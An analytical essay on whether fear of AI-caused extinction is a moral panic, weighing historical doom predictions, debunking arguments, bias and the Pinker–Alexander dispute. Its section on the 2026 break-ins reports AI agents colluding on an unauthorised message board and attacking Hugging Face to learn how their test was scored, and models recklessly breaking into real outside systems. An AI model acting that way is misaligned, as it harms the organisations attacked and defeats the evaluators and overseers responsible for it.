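"Technopanic" is a looser term, because it doesn't require the response to be excessive. The policy analyst Adam Thierer used it in 2013 for "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accept that a technology can cause a technopanic and still be dangerous. The signs they list include quasi-religious language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation and a failure to mention trade-offs. But people can also write this way about real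 dangers.

AI clearly meets the criterion of concern, since 64% of Americans think it is developing too quickly.

Hostility is less clear. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and the machine in most extinction warnings does not exist yet. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe the alarm over AI as an inverted moral panic, promoted mainly by the heads and investors of AI companies rather than outside moralists, and directed at an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own products. The industry itself does face hostility. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Posters at protests show killer robots, but also surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots'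 water use, so it's hard to tell how much of the anger is about extinction.

Majorities of both main American parties agree that AI is moving too fast, but even powerful people disagree about extinction. Senator Ted Cruz and the Pentagon, for example, disagreed over Jacob Coxon's warning. Garland argues that unified panics have become rarer because their targets now have defenders and their own media, and that many episodes turn into "culture wars" between rival groups. Garland's account describes the argument over AI better than Cohen's model does.

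Attention to the risk of extinction from AI surged in 2023, faded, and surged again in September 2026. Worry about AI in general has stayed close to its 2023 level for longer than a panic usually lasts.

Disproportion matters most, because without it the other four features could describe a sensible response to an emergency. As Garland points out, anyone who calls a reaction disproportionate invites a dispute about how serious the problem is. Such disputes are hard to settle when people fear something that hasn't happened.

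Goode replies that researchers can measure disproportion, and gives the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s as an example. In 1966 the head of a state drug commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today". The press falsely reported that six young men on the drug had stared at the sun until they went blind. The journal *Science* published a shoddy study linking LSD to chromosome damage, and the careful refutation got far less attention. Alcohol, which can also cause hallucinations and delusions, caused far less outrage. Goode also lists general signs of disproportion, such as false atrocity stories, rare outcomes presented as typical and words like "plague".

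Some of these clues fit AI. Yuval Noah Harari's story about GPT-4 and the captcha left out how much the researchers had helped the model. But Goode could compare LSD with alcohol because people had been taking both and doctors could see the results. Nobody can make that kind of comparison for extinction. Critics who compare the fear with the deaths AI has caused so far will find any fear of a first-time disaster excessive, even a justified one.

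*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) defines moral panic partly by disproportion and describes fears of human extinction as "clearly exaggerated". Under that definition, critics have to judge the risk before they can call the fear a moral panic. If they are right that the fear is exaggerated, the label may fit, but it would be circular to use the label as evidence of exaggeration.

Scholars have wrongly judged fears to be exaggerated before. In the 1970s and 1980s some left-wing criminologists dismissed fear of crime as a media panic while recorded crime kept rising. Jock Young, possibly the first person to use the term "moral panic" in print, later led a group of left-wing criminologists who insisted on taking crime seriously. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics, set out to debunk the panic over child pornography on the internet. He found that the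 problem was real, neglected and worse than most people could imagine.

### Radio, comics and chatbots

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) finds nearly the same worries about novels, comic books, television, video games and social media.

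Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, often because they blame it for other changes in society. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can offer useful advice, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

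This account fits fears about children befriending chatbots better than it fits fears of extinction. Orben's cases are about addiction, aggression and unhappiness, mostly among young people, and none involves a fear that radio or comics would cause human extinction.

The cycle is also weaker evidence that past fears were wrong than it seems. According to Orben, research never settled the worries about radio or television; people just moved on to something newer. Familiarity may explain part of this. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people who have experience with a new technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. But people can also get used to harmful things. Orben also cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too heavily to change it easily.

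The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt that AI had its own panic in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the first articles about it covered topics such as students using it to cheat. Weiss-Blatt identifies a turning point in February 2023, when a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer later said that a company normally fixes a bug and apologises, but this one had become one of the Times's most-read stories ever. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The extinction statement followed in May, and in June the cover of *Time* read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

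Weiss-Blatt makes a good case that editors were competing for frightening headlines. But GPT-4 also came out in March 2023, and a real advance in the technology could have produced much of the same timeline. Weiss-Blatt also notes that many people who signed the March letter did not believe in the risk of extinction and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

### How an apocalypse goes out of fashion

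The most detailed version of the argument from history is Ben Landau-Taylor's, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026. Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, thinks popular predictions of technological doom go through the same steps:

1. Careful thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went to its furthest extreme. Their reasoning is usually sound, but few people outside intellectual circles notice.
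2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. The arguments are looser, though the more scrupulous thinkers still state their assumptions.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats.
4. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, most people lose interest. Nobody announces that the danger has passed.

Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived.

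Fears of nuclear weapons changed form several times. People first feared that the explosions themselves would end civilisation. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of "cobalt bombs", whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and people began to fear a permanently poisoned planet. By the 1980s they feared a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. Fears about industry changed similarly. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that resources would run out and pollution would poison the world. Later, activists and film-makers turned forecasts of global warming into a belief that the planet would become uninhabitable.

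Landau-Taylor thinks AI reached the third step only recently. He notes that the movement's leading thinkers still state their caveats, as the *AI 2027* team did by adding a note about the date in the title. If people began to fear AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they should lose interest between about 2042 and 2052.

This is a plausible account of how fears become popular and fade, but a true prediction could also go through the first three steps. Landau-Taylor accepts that the activists' failed deadlines may have little bearing on the more rigorous case for doom. He also thinks that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918, and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He doubts the AI predictions because he thinks their supporters jump from "possible" to "soon" without justification, an objection that doesn't depend on whether anyone has predicted an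 apocalypse before.

### Comparisons with religious prophecy

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that AI doomism was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion" (quoted in Weiss-Blatt, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Techdirt). Thelot develops this comparison in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Thelot finds six stages in such stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, and researchers rescue humanity by giving the superintelligence human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than for policy.

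The six stages are so general that a story about a real danger can fit them too. Thelot's example of a non-religious rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit planets, and astronomers can calculate their paths. The AI version also combines the beliefs of different people. Those who expect AI to free humans from their bodies are usually optimists, and many pessimists expect no utopia.

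Landau-Taylor rejects a close comparison between fear of technology and Christian movements that expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. He finds that the two kinds of belief affect believers in remarkably similar ways, but people who fear technology expect destruction. Another difference is that people can test some of the reasons for fearing AI, for instance by checking how a model behaves when someone tries to shut it down, but they can't test a revelation.

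The comparison with earlier panics is strongest when people explain away failed predictions. Weiss-Blatt expects that AI doomers will never admit they were wrong if no catastrophe comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky refuses to say when superhuman AI will arrive, which may be honest but means that no year can prove him wrong. Others have given timeframes. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction could still come true as late as 2043.

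Critics say the warnings about AI have already failed, often citing GPT-2, a model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release. But OpenAI was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Similarly, the 2023 letter called for a pause but did not predict that the next model would kill everyone.

### Which past fears to count

The argument from history depends heavily on the choice of past cases. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a conference in December 2024 that people had once expected trains, electricity and much else to end the world, but there is little evidence that they did. Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after several people were electrocuted, but these were fears of local harm. Landau-Taylor, who shares Guo's scepticism about AI doom, looked for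 popular fears of a technological apocalypse in the age of trains and electric light and found none.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a sense of how much the choice of past predictions matters. After *n* failed predictions in a row, it puts the chance that the next one comes true at 1/(*n* + 2). Thelot's list of 200 end dates gives about 0.5%. Landau-Taylor discusses about eight popular apocalypses caused by technology, which gives 10%. Neither number is a serious estimate for AI, because the rule treats every prediction as equally credible, whether a preacher or a physicist made it. Even a 0.5% chance of extinction would be frightening, though.

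Some of the eight haven't clearly failed, either. Nuclear weapons still exist, so decades without a nuclear war show only that the worst has not happened yet.

People who worry about AI reply that earlier panics lacked comparable support from experts. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. In the case of AI, some of the field's most respected researchers are among those giving warnings, and surveys of AI researchers suggest that they are not a tiny fringe.

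This is a good reply to comparisons with trains and comic books, but a weaker one to Landau-Taylor, whose examples include many eminent scientists. Szilard was a great nuclear physicist. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its makers think humanity is to catastrophe. A more useful question is whether experts are making predictions within their own field. Ehrlich was a zoologist who made predictions about farming and human societies. Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks, but that doesn't make him an authority on whether governments could contain a dangerous one.

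### Warnings that prevented the disaster

A prediction can also fail because people acted on it. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Palladium lists the switch among the problems that industry solved, along with smog and dirty rivers. But Landau-Taylor also says most wealthy countries made pollution controls compulsory in the 1970s. People who warned about pollution may have been wrong about the outcome partly because they helped change it.

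The Year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade on the problem, governments paid billions for repairs, and the United States and Russia worked together to prevent false alarms of a nuclear attack. Almost nothing went wrong when the date changed, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. The repairs fixed real faults, but some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests the wilder predictions were exaggerated.

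Without such a check, anyone could excuse a failed prediction by saying the warning had worked. Ehrlich's supporters can't easily make that excuse. New varieties of wheat and rice helped prevent the famines he predicted, but plant breeders had started developing the wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, long before his book.

The ozone hole and the Year 2000 bug are little reason for reassurance about AI. Chemists found substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and programmers knew how to store a year as four digits, but there is no agreed method for making a superintelligent machine safe.

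### Forecasts that nobody could live to confirm

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. When a Techdirt reader asked whether sceptics would admit they were wrong if the catastrophe occurred, another replied, "No, because we'll be dead by then." Every surviving society will therefore find that all past predictions of extinction were wrong, however dangerous its history was.

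Suppose there are 1,000 planets on which civilisation faces five dangers, one after another, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 590 planets survive (1,000 × 0.9⁵). On another 1,000 planets each danger has only a 0.1% chance, and about 995 survive. Historians on every surviving planet find five failed predictions of extinction, so the record looks the same on the dangerous planets as on the safe ones.

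Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think survival is no evidence either way, since the survivors could not have observed anything else. Others think it is evidence of safety, because more of the safe planets survive. On the second view, a survivor who began by thinking the two kinds of planet equally likely should lower the probability of being on a dangerous one from 50% to about 37% (590 out of 1,585). Five failed predictions would then be at most modestly reassuring.

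This does not excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters. If famine had killed hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, plenty of survivors could have said that Ehrlich was right, so his failure counts against him. People who warn about AI also make predictions that survivors can check, such as that AI systems will break out of tests or deceive the people who run them. How often those predictions come true is better evidence about their judgment than humanity's survival so far.

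## When explaining a fear gives a reason to doubt it

The danger from AI could be real even if people's fear of it came from films, frightened friends or a gloomy temperament. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that benzene's ring shape came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The benzene molecule is a ring, even though daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala describe the fallacy as confusing the context of discovery (how somebody came by an idea) with the context of justification (what supports it).

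The writer C. S. Lewis called a common version of this Bulverism, after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented in the 1940s. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he need never refute anybody again, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and then explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis's own rule, in the passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why".

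Lewis's example was a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Finding out whether this is wishful thinking requires checking his sum, not studying his wishes. If the sum is wrong, his wishes may then explain the mistake. A reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another passage, in which Lewis accepts that all beliefs have causes but counts a reason as a special kind of cause. A Bulverist assumes that he has reasons for his own beliefs but that his opponents' beliefs have only ordinary causes.

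*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an essay posted online, comes close to pure Bulverism. It connects extreme fear of AI with paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, schizophrenia and the grandiosity of bipolar mania, but gives no clinical evidence that people who fear AI have these conditions more often than others. One commenter, who was not an "AI doomer", replied that AI might disrupt American politics so badly that the United States stopped protecting trade from pirates, and that the loss of supplies could then kill a great many people. That mechanism may be far-fetched, but someone who knows about shipping could check it.

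Lewis's rule is hard to follow when people can't check the argument themselves. Few can judge a technical argument about how neural networks acquire goals, so most rely on how worried the experts seem. If the experts would be just as worried about a harmless machine, people can't use that worry to judge whether a machine is dangerous.

### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, starts with someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin has no connection with the truth, so once she remembers how she formed the belief, she has no business holding on to it. Kahane calls such processes "off track" and sets out the argument in two premises:

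1. Process X explains why a person holds a belief.
2. X is off track, which means roughly that it would produce the belief whether or not it was true.

The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified, not that it is false. If she believes it will rain tomorrow because of how the coin landed, it may still rain.

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it seems, because an off-track process debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, so his lack of musical talent is part of the full explanation of why he believed in relativity. That doesn't discredit relativity, because he also had reasons for believing it. Somebody who became interested in AI after watching *The Terminator* and then spent ten years studying neural networks is more like Einstein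 than like the woman with the coin.

Kahane's other example is a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, the disease might have driven Marx to look for good reasons and find them. Or it might also have distorted his search, so that he accepted any argument that suited his mood. The second possibility is a serious worry about AI pessimism. Clever people who started out frightened could spend years improving their arguments for a conclusion they would never have dropped. But others could still look for flaws in the written arguments.

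In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives an example in which the cause of a belief also justifies it. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. "You only believe that because you remember the name" is therefore not a criticism, and neither is "You're only afraid of AI because AI agents keep breaking into companies."

Debunking arguments are strongest against beliefs that rest on intuition because people have no further reasons to give. Kahane has moral beliefs in mind, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself, but people can support or undermine predictions about AI with facts about machines. Still, a p(doom) is usually part evidence and part gut feeling. Someone may have good reasons for thinking that AI could escape human control but only a feeling for choosing 20% rather than 2%. A critic could debunk that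 feeling, and so cast doubt on the number, without undermining the reasons.

### What an alarm is worth

Probability shows how much a successful debunking argument should change someone's mind. Suppose 10% of technologies like AI are dangerous. Suppose also that experts raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and, because they are nervous people, about 60% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The experts raise 90 true alarms and 540 false ones, so only 90 of the 630 alarms, or about 14%, are true.

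An alarm from such nervous experts is only weak evidence of danger, raising its probability from 10% to 14%. Their silence would be stronger evidence of safety, because they stay quiet about 360 safe technologies and only 10 dangerous ones. If nobody had raised an alarm about AI, the probability of danger would fall to under 3%.

The debunker's second premise describes experts who are equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not there is anything to fear. The table compares them with the first group and with a perverse group who raise it more often when there is nothing to fear.

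| Chance of alarm if danger is real | Chance of alarm if it is not | Probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 7% |

In the middle row, the alarm doesn't change the probability, which stays at 10%. Someone who raised their estimate to 14% because of the alarm should return to 10%, but a critic who wants to go lower needs other evidence, such as a reason to think the machines are easy to control. Meredith Whittaker's remark about ghost stories could at most show that the middle row applies.

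An alarm lowers the probability of danger only in the last row. Jong and Visala discuss processes of this kind, which they call falsehood-tracking, in relation to religious belief. Public alarm about AI would be a sign of safety if, for example, people who knew about real dangers signed confidentiality agreements while people who only imagined dangers talked freely. But nobody seems to have shown that alarm about AI works this way, and critics who treat the fear itself as proof that nothing is wrong are assuming that it does.

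The number of people raising the alarm matters only if they reached their views independently. Alarms from five experts of the first, nervous kind raise the probability from 10% to about 46% if each expert judged separately, but only to 14%, the same as a single alarm, if four of them are repeating the fifth. So if critics can demonstrate contagion, people should give a crowd of worried experts less weight, but not ignore it.

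### Whether worried people change their minds

One way to test the second premise is to see whether worried people respond to evidence. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. If AI pessimists are like her, they should be as frightened after good news about AI as after bad news.

Some people have clearly changed their forecasts. In 2025 an *AI 2027* author wrote that his forecast for artificial general intelligence had moved about a year later over the previous twelve months, and that he now saw a 50% chance of it by the end of 2028. In November 2026 the group behind the scenario moved its forecast earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. In a LessWrong discussion,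 a person who had followed the subject since the early 2000s described a similar reversal. Around 2005 they expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. They gave up that forecast by about 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT had appeared, and returned to it after GPT-3.5.

These people changed their minds about *when* powerful AI would arrive. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that evidence for AI arriving later is hardly evidence that it will be safe when it arrives. There are fewer examples of people changing their minds about the danger itself. In one, the Effective Altruism Forum post *my ai vibes are shifting*, the writer's p(doom) fell from 5% to 1%. A commenter could not see how the considerations in the post accounted for that drop, which suggests that people may also become calmer for reasons they can't fully explain.

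In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander lists ways AI progress could stall and prove his timeline wrong. Improvement may be harder at the top of the human range, where AI has less to learn from. AI may also need to keep learning on the job in a way that current workarounds can't provide, or the world could run short of computing power around 2028.

The general public seems less responsive to changes in AI. Pew's figure for concern about AI has hardly moved since 2023, though the technology has changed enormously. Critics could take this as a sign that the concern has little to do with what AI can do. But Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited, so the figure may have stayed level because both feelings grew.

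Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different test. If a gloomy temperament caused their fear of AI, they should be gloomy about other things too. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they say they are more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They also think humanity is broadly on a good path and the future will probably be wonderful if people don't build a superintelligence too soon.

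This is their account of themselves, written in reply to the accusation. It is still decent evidence against a general pessimism, since both men have published a great deal and anyone could check the account against their work. But it doesn't rule out a bias about AI in particular. People who have spent twenty years warning about one danger, among friends who do the same, could be optimistic about nanotechnology and still find it very hard to change their minds about AI.

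Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the idea that a sensible person should count the frightening stories and the hopeful ones and end up somewhere in the middle. If someone predicted that in two hundred years there would be exactly eight whales, all of them purple, the prediction would be absurd however many stories people wrote about how it came true, because it is so specific. They think a good outcome from superintelligence is just as specific. This is disputable, because engineers would be aiming for the good outcome and nobody is aiming for purple whales. But that dispute is about how well engineers can aim, so the temperament of the people having it is irrelevant.

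### The break-ins of 2026

People had actual incidents to respond to between July and September 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking.

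Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

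Karina Vold's argument for existential risk depends on the premises that people may fail to control a machine and that it may do things they don't want. The break-ins are good evidence for both, at least for current machines and for companies that misconfigure their networks. They are poor evidence that an AI would want to hurt anyone. The agents at Hugging Face behaved more like students trying to get hold of the marking scheme than like attackers trying to harm people. The incidents also don't show that such agents could defeat a determined human response, let alone kill everyone.

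How much the break-ins should raise anyone's p(doom) depends on how surprising they would be if AI were safe in the long run. Someone who thinks every new technology has a reckless phase, which engineers then fix, would have expected something like them. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discusses the incidents and still thinks the doomers are wrong. Neither Kaplan nor Yudkowsky, who remains worried, is a doting mother just for keeping his view, since both could have expected the break-ins and disagreed about what comes afterwards.

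However, the incidents weaken the debunking argument. In 2023, people who feared that AI systems would slip out of human control relied mostly on theory. Someone who became more worried in August 2026 because 700 agents had attacked a company is in White's position with baby Owen, since the cause of the belief is also a reason for it. A critic can argue that the reason is weak, but not that the fear would have arisen anyway.

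METR's review of October 2026 is a better test of whether worried people can report good news. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. METR exists largely because people worry about such harm, so if fear determined its conclusions, we would expect it to have rejected the claim.

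METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A sceptic can fairly cite METR's review against anyone who thinks that the models of July 2026 were about to cause a catastrophe. But the review offers much less reassurance about later models, because AI companies are trying to make them more capable.

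### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025, Valentine (2025) suggested that if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today", worried people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine, a member of the LessWrong community since 2011, did not ask anyone to stop worrying before then and had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

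The proposal rests on a psychological theory. Valentine suggested that some very clever people may carry distress from infancy, before they had words or even a sense of separate objects. On this theory, they can't see the pain directly, so it affects how the whole world looks to them, and they express it by describing the world as terrifying. When such people gather, they confirm one another's horror. This feels a little like comfort but never provides it, so their descriptions have to grow darker. Valentine compared the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise for ever.

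One reader said this was too much like Bulverism. The theory is speculative, and Valentine admitted to being unsure whether anything like it was going on. But Valentine accepted that AI posed a real problem and, unlike a Bulverist, offered to be proved wrong, asking everyone to agree in advance on what they would expect to see if the theory were true and if it were false.

But 2028 is a poor test. One commenter estimated that most people who expect powerful AI fairly soon think it is most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. Another asked what would show that worrying had been unnecessary. A superintelligence that arrived and did no harm would show it, but waiting for that is "like pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The same person would have been reassured by earlier signs, such as algorithms improving more slowly even after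 companies had started using capable coding software.

Valentine answered that these replies were about dates, while the question was what people would see if distress rather than the facts were driving the talk of doom. Nobody in the discussion gave a good answer. Valentine suggested that in 2028 there might be "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom", but a real danger that was growing and had not yet arrived would look the same.

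As of December 2026, thirteen months before the deadline, the original condition looks unlikely to be met. AI agents have attacked a company, and an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. These events don't refute the theory about distress, since people can be traumatised and also right, but the deadline will probably pass with nothing settled.

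### Biases that favour calm

Critics who explain fear of AI by psychology rarely apply the same method to people who aren't afraid. Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute may have debunking explanations. Many such explanations could be offered for calm about AI.

The most familiar is optimism bias, the tendency to think bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein published a study in which 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Later researchers argued that part of this is a statistical illusion. If a disease strikes 5% of people and everyone knows who will get it, the other 95% can truthfully say their risk is below average.

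It's unclear how far optimism bias applies to extinction, which would happen to everyone at once, so nobody could expect to fare better than other people. The fluency studies showed that people can be pessimistic about their country but not about themselves, so the bias may keep them from worrying about their own deaths without making them confident about humanity.

People also tend to expect normal conditions to continue, which psychologists sometimes call normalcy bias. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room while smoke poured in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When students sat with two people who were secretly working for the researchers and ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on writing. Many later said they had taken the smoke for steam or something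 else harmless.

Calm can spread just as fear does in Whittaker's contagious ghost stories. It spread in Latané and Darley's experiment because each student took the others' behaviour as information. The same could happen in an office where everybody is building AI and nobody seems alarmed. The calm students came to no harm, because nothing was on fire. People find it hard to stop expecting tomorrow to resemble today, even when it won't, because that expectation is usually correct.

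Kahane lists self-interest among the common distorting influences on belief. An engineer who concluded that AI might kill everyone would have to choose between acting on that conclusion and keeping a very good salary. Jacob Coxon resigned, but others may find it easier not to reach the conclusion. Money can also bias people toward pessimism, because a researcher who lives on grants for AI safety would lose them if the danger went away. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives some evidence from people with less at stake. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Academics have interests of their own, but most would not lose a company salary or a safety grant by answering differently.

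Biases towards fear and biases towards calm cancel out only if they are equally strong, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. If biases towards fear triple the odds and biases towards calm halve them, a person subject to both will estimate about 14%. If biases towards calm instead divide the odds by ten, the person will estimate about 3%.

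The biases also affect different people. A member of an anxious online forum may have a lot of the first kind and little of the second, while an investor in AI companies may have the reverse. The average of their opinions would depend mainly on how many of each a survey included.

Doubting both sides doesn't lead to calm either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that somebody who could only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" would already have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. They are right about that, but people who have no idea shouldn't automatically say fifty-fifty. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's own prediction about purple whales deserves a far lower probability.

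### Pinker and Alexander

All of this came up in a public quarrel between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026. The dispute went back to at least 2018, when Pinker expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his book *Enlightenment Now*. The blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replied that there was a careful case for AI safety that did not depend on cognitive biases. It also argued that Pinker begged the question by objecting to the money spent on AI safety, since whether that money was well spent depended on whether the risk was serious.

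Five years later Pinker was still mixing the two subjects. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in 2023, he criticized the argument for its dubious assumptions. But he also wrote that people who fear AI shared a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which he said had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of supercomputers full of uploaded minds. A person's other opinions may be a reason to listen less carefully, but they don't weaken the person's argument.

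On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or sharing posts in which others said, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy and that they are paranoid. The first claim is almost word for word what Ezekiel Bulver's mother said to his father in C. S. Lewis's essay "Bulverism". It would also be an odd explanation, because men tend to rate most risks lower than women do.

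Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later because he thought staged debates reward clever put-downs and are no way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever having called him names. But he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", adding that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. The distinction is sound and "preposterous" does criticise an idea, but "paranoid" attacks the person, no matter who wrote it.

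His main argument in the letter was about AI. He said that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, promised to address the arguments before "directly impugning your honor". His reply relies only on the claims that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass human beings. He added that mental abilities tend to go together, in people and in rats, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence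 can't be compared along one scale. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's other point, because even a perfect reasoner may have to wait for the result of an experiment.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record and found that he had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much. In 2022, the two debated whether larger models would learn to answer questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected that they would. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could answer such questions easily.

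This is a fairly good debunking argument against a sceptic. If Pinker's method would lead him to conclude "it won't improve much from here" whatever AI is about to do, that conclusion deserves little weight the next time he reaches it. The argument is better than a remark about lifestyles because it concerns predictions that people can check. But all three predictions were about how capable AI would become, so Pinker could have been wrong about every one of them and still be right that a very capable machine would not want to kill anybody.

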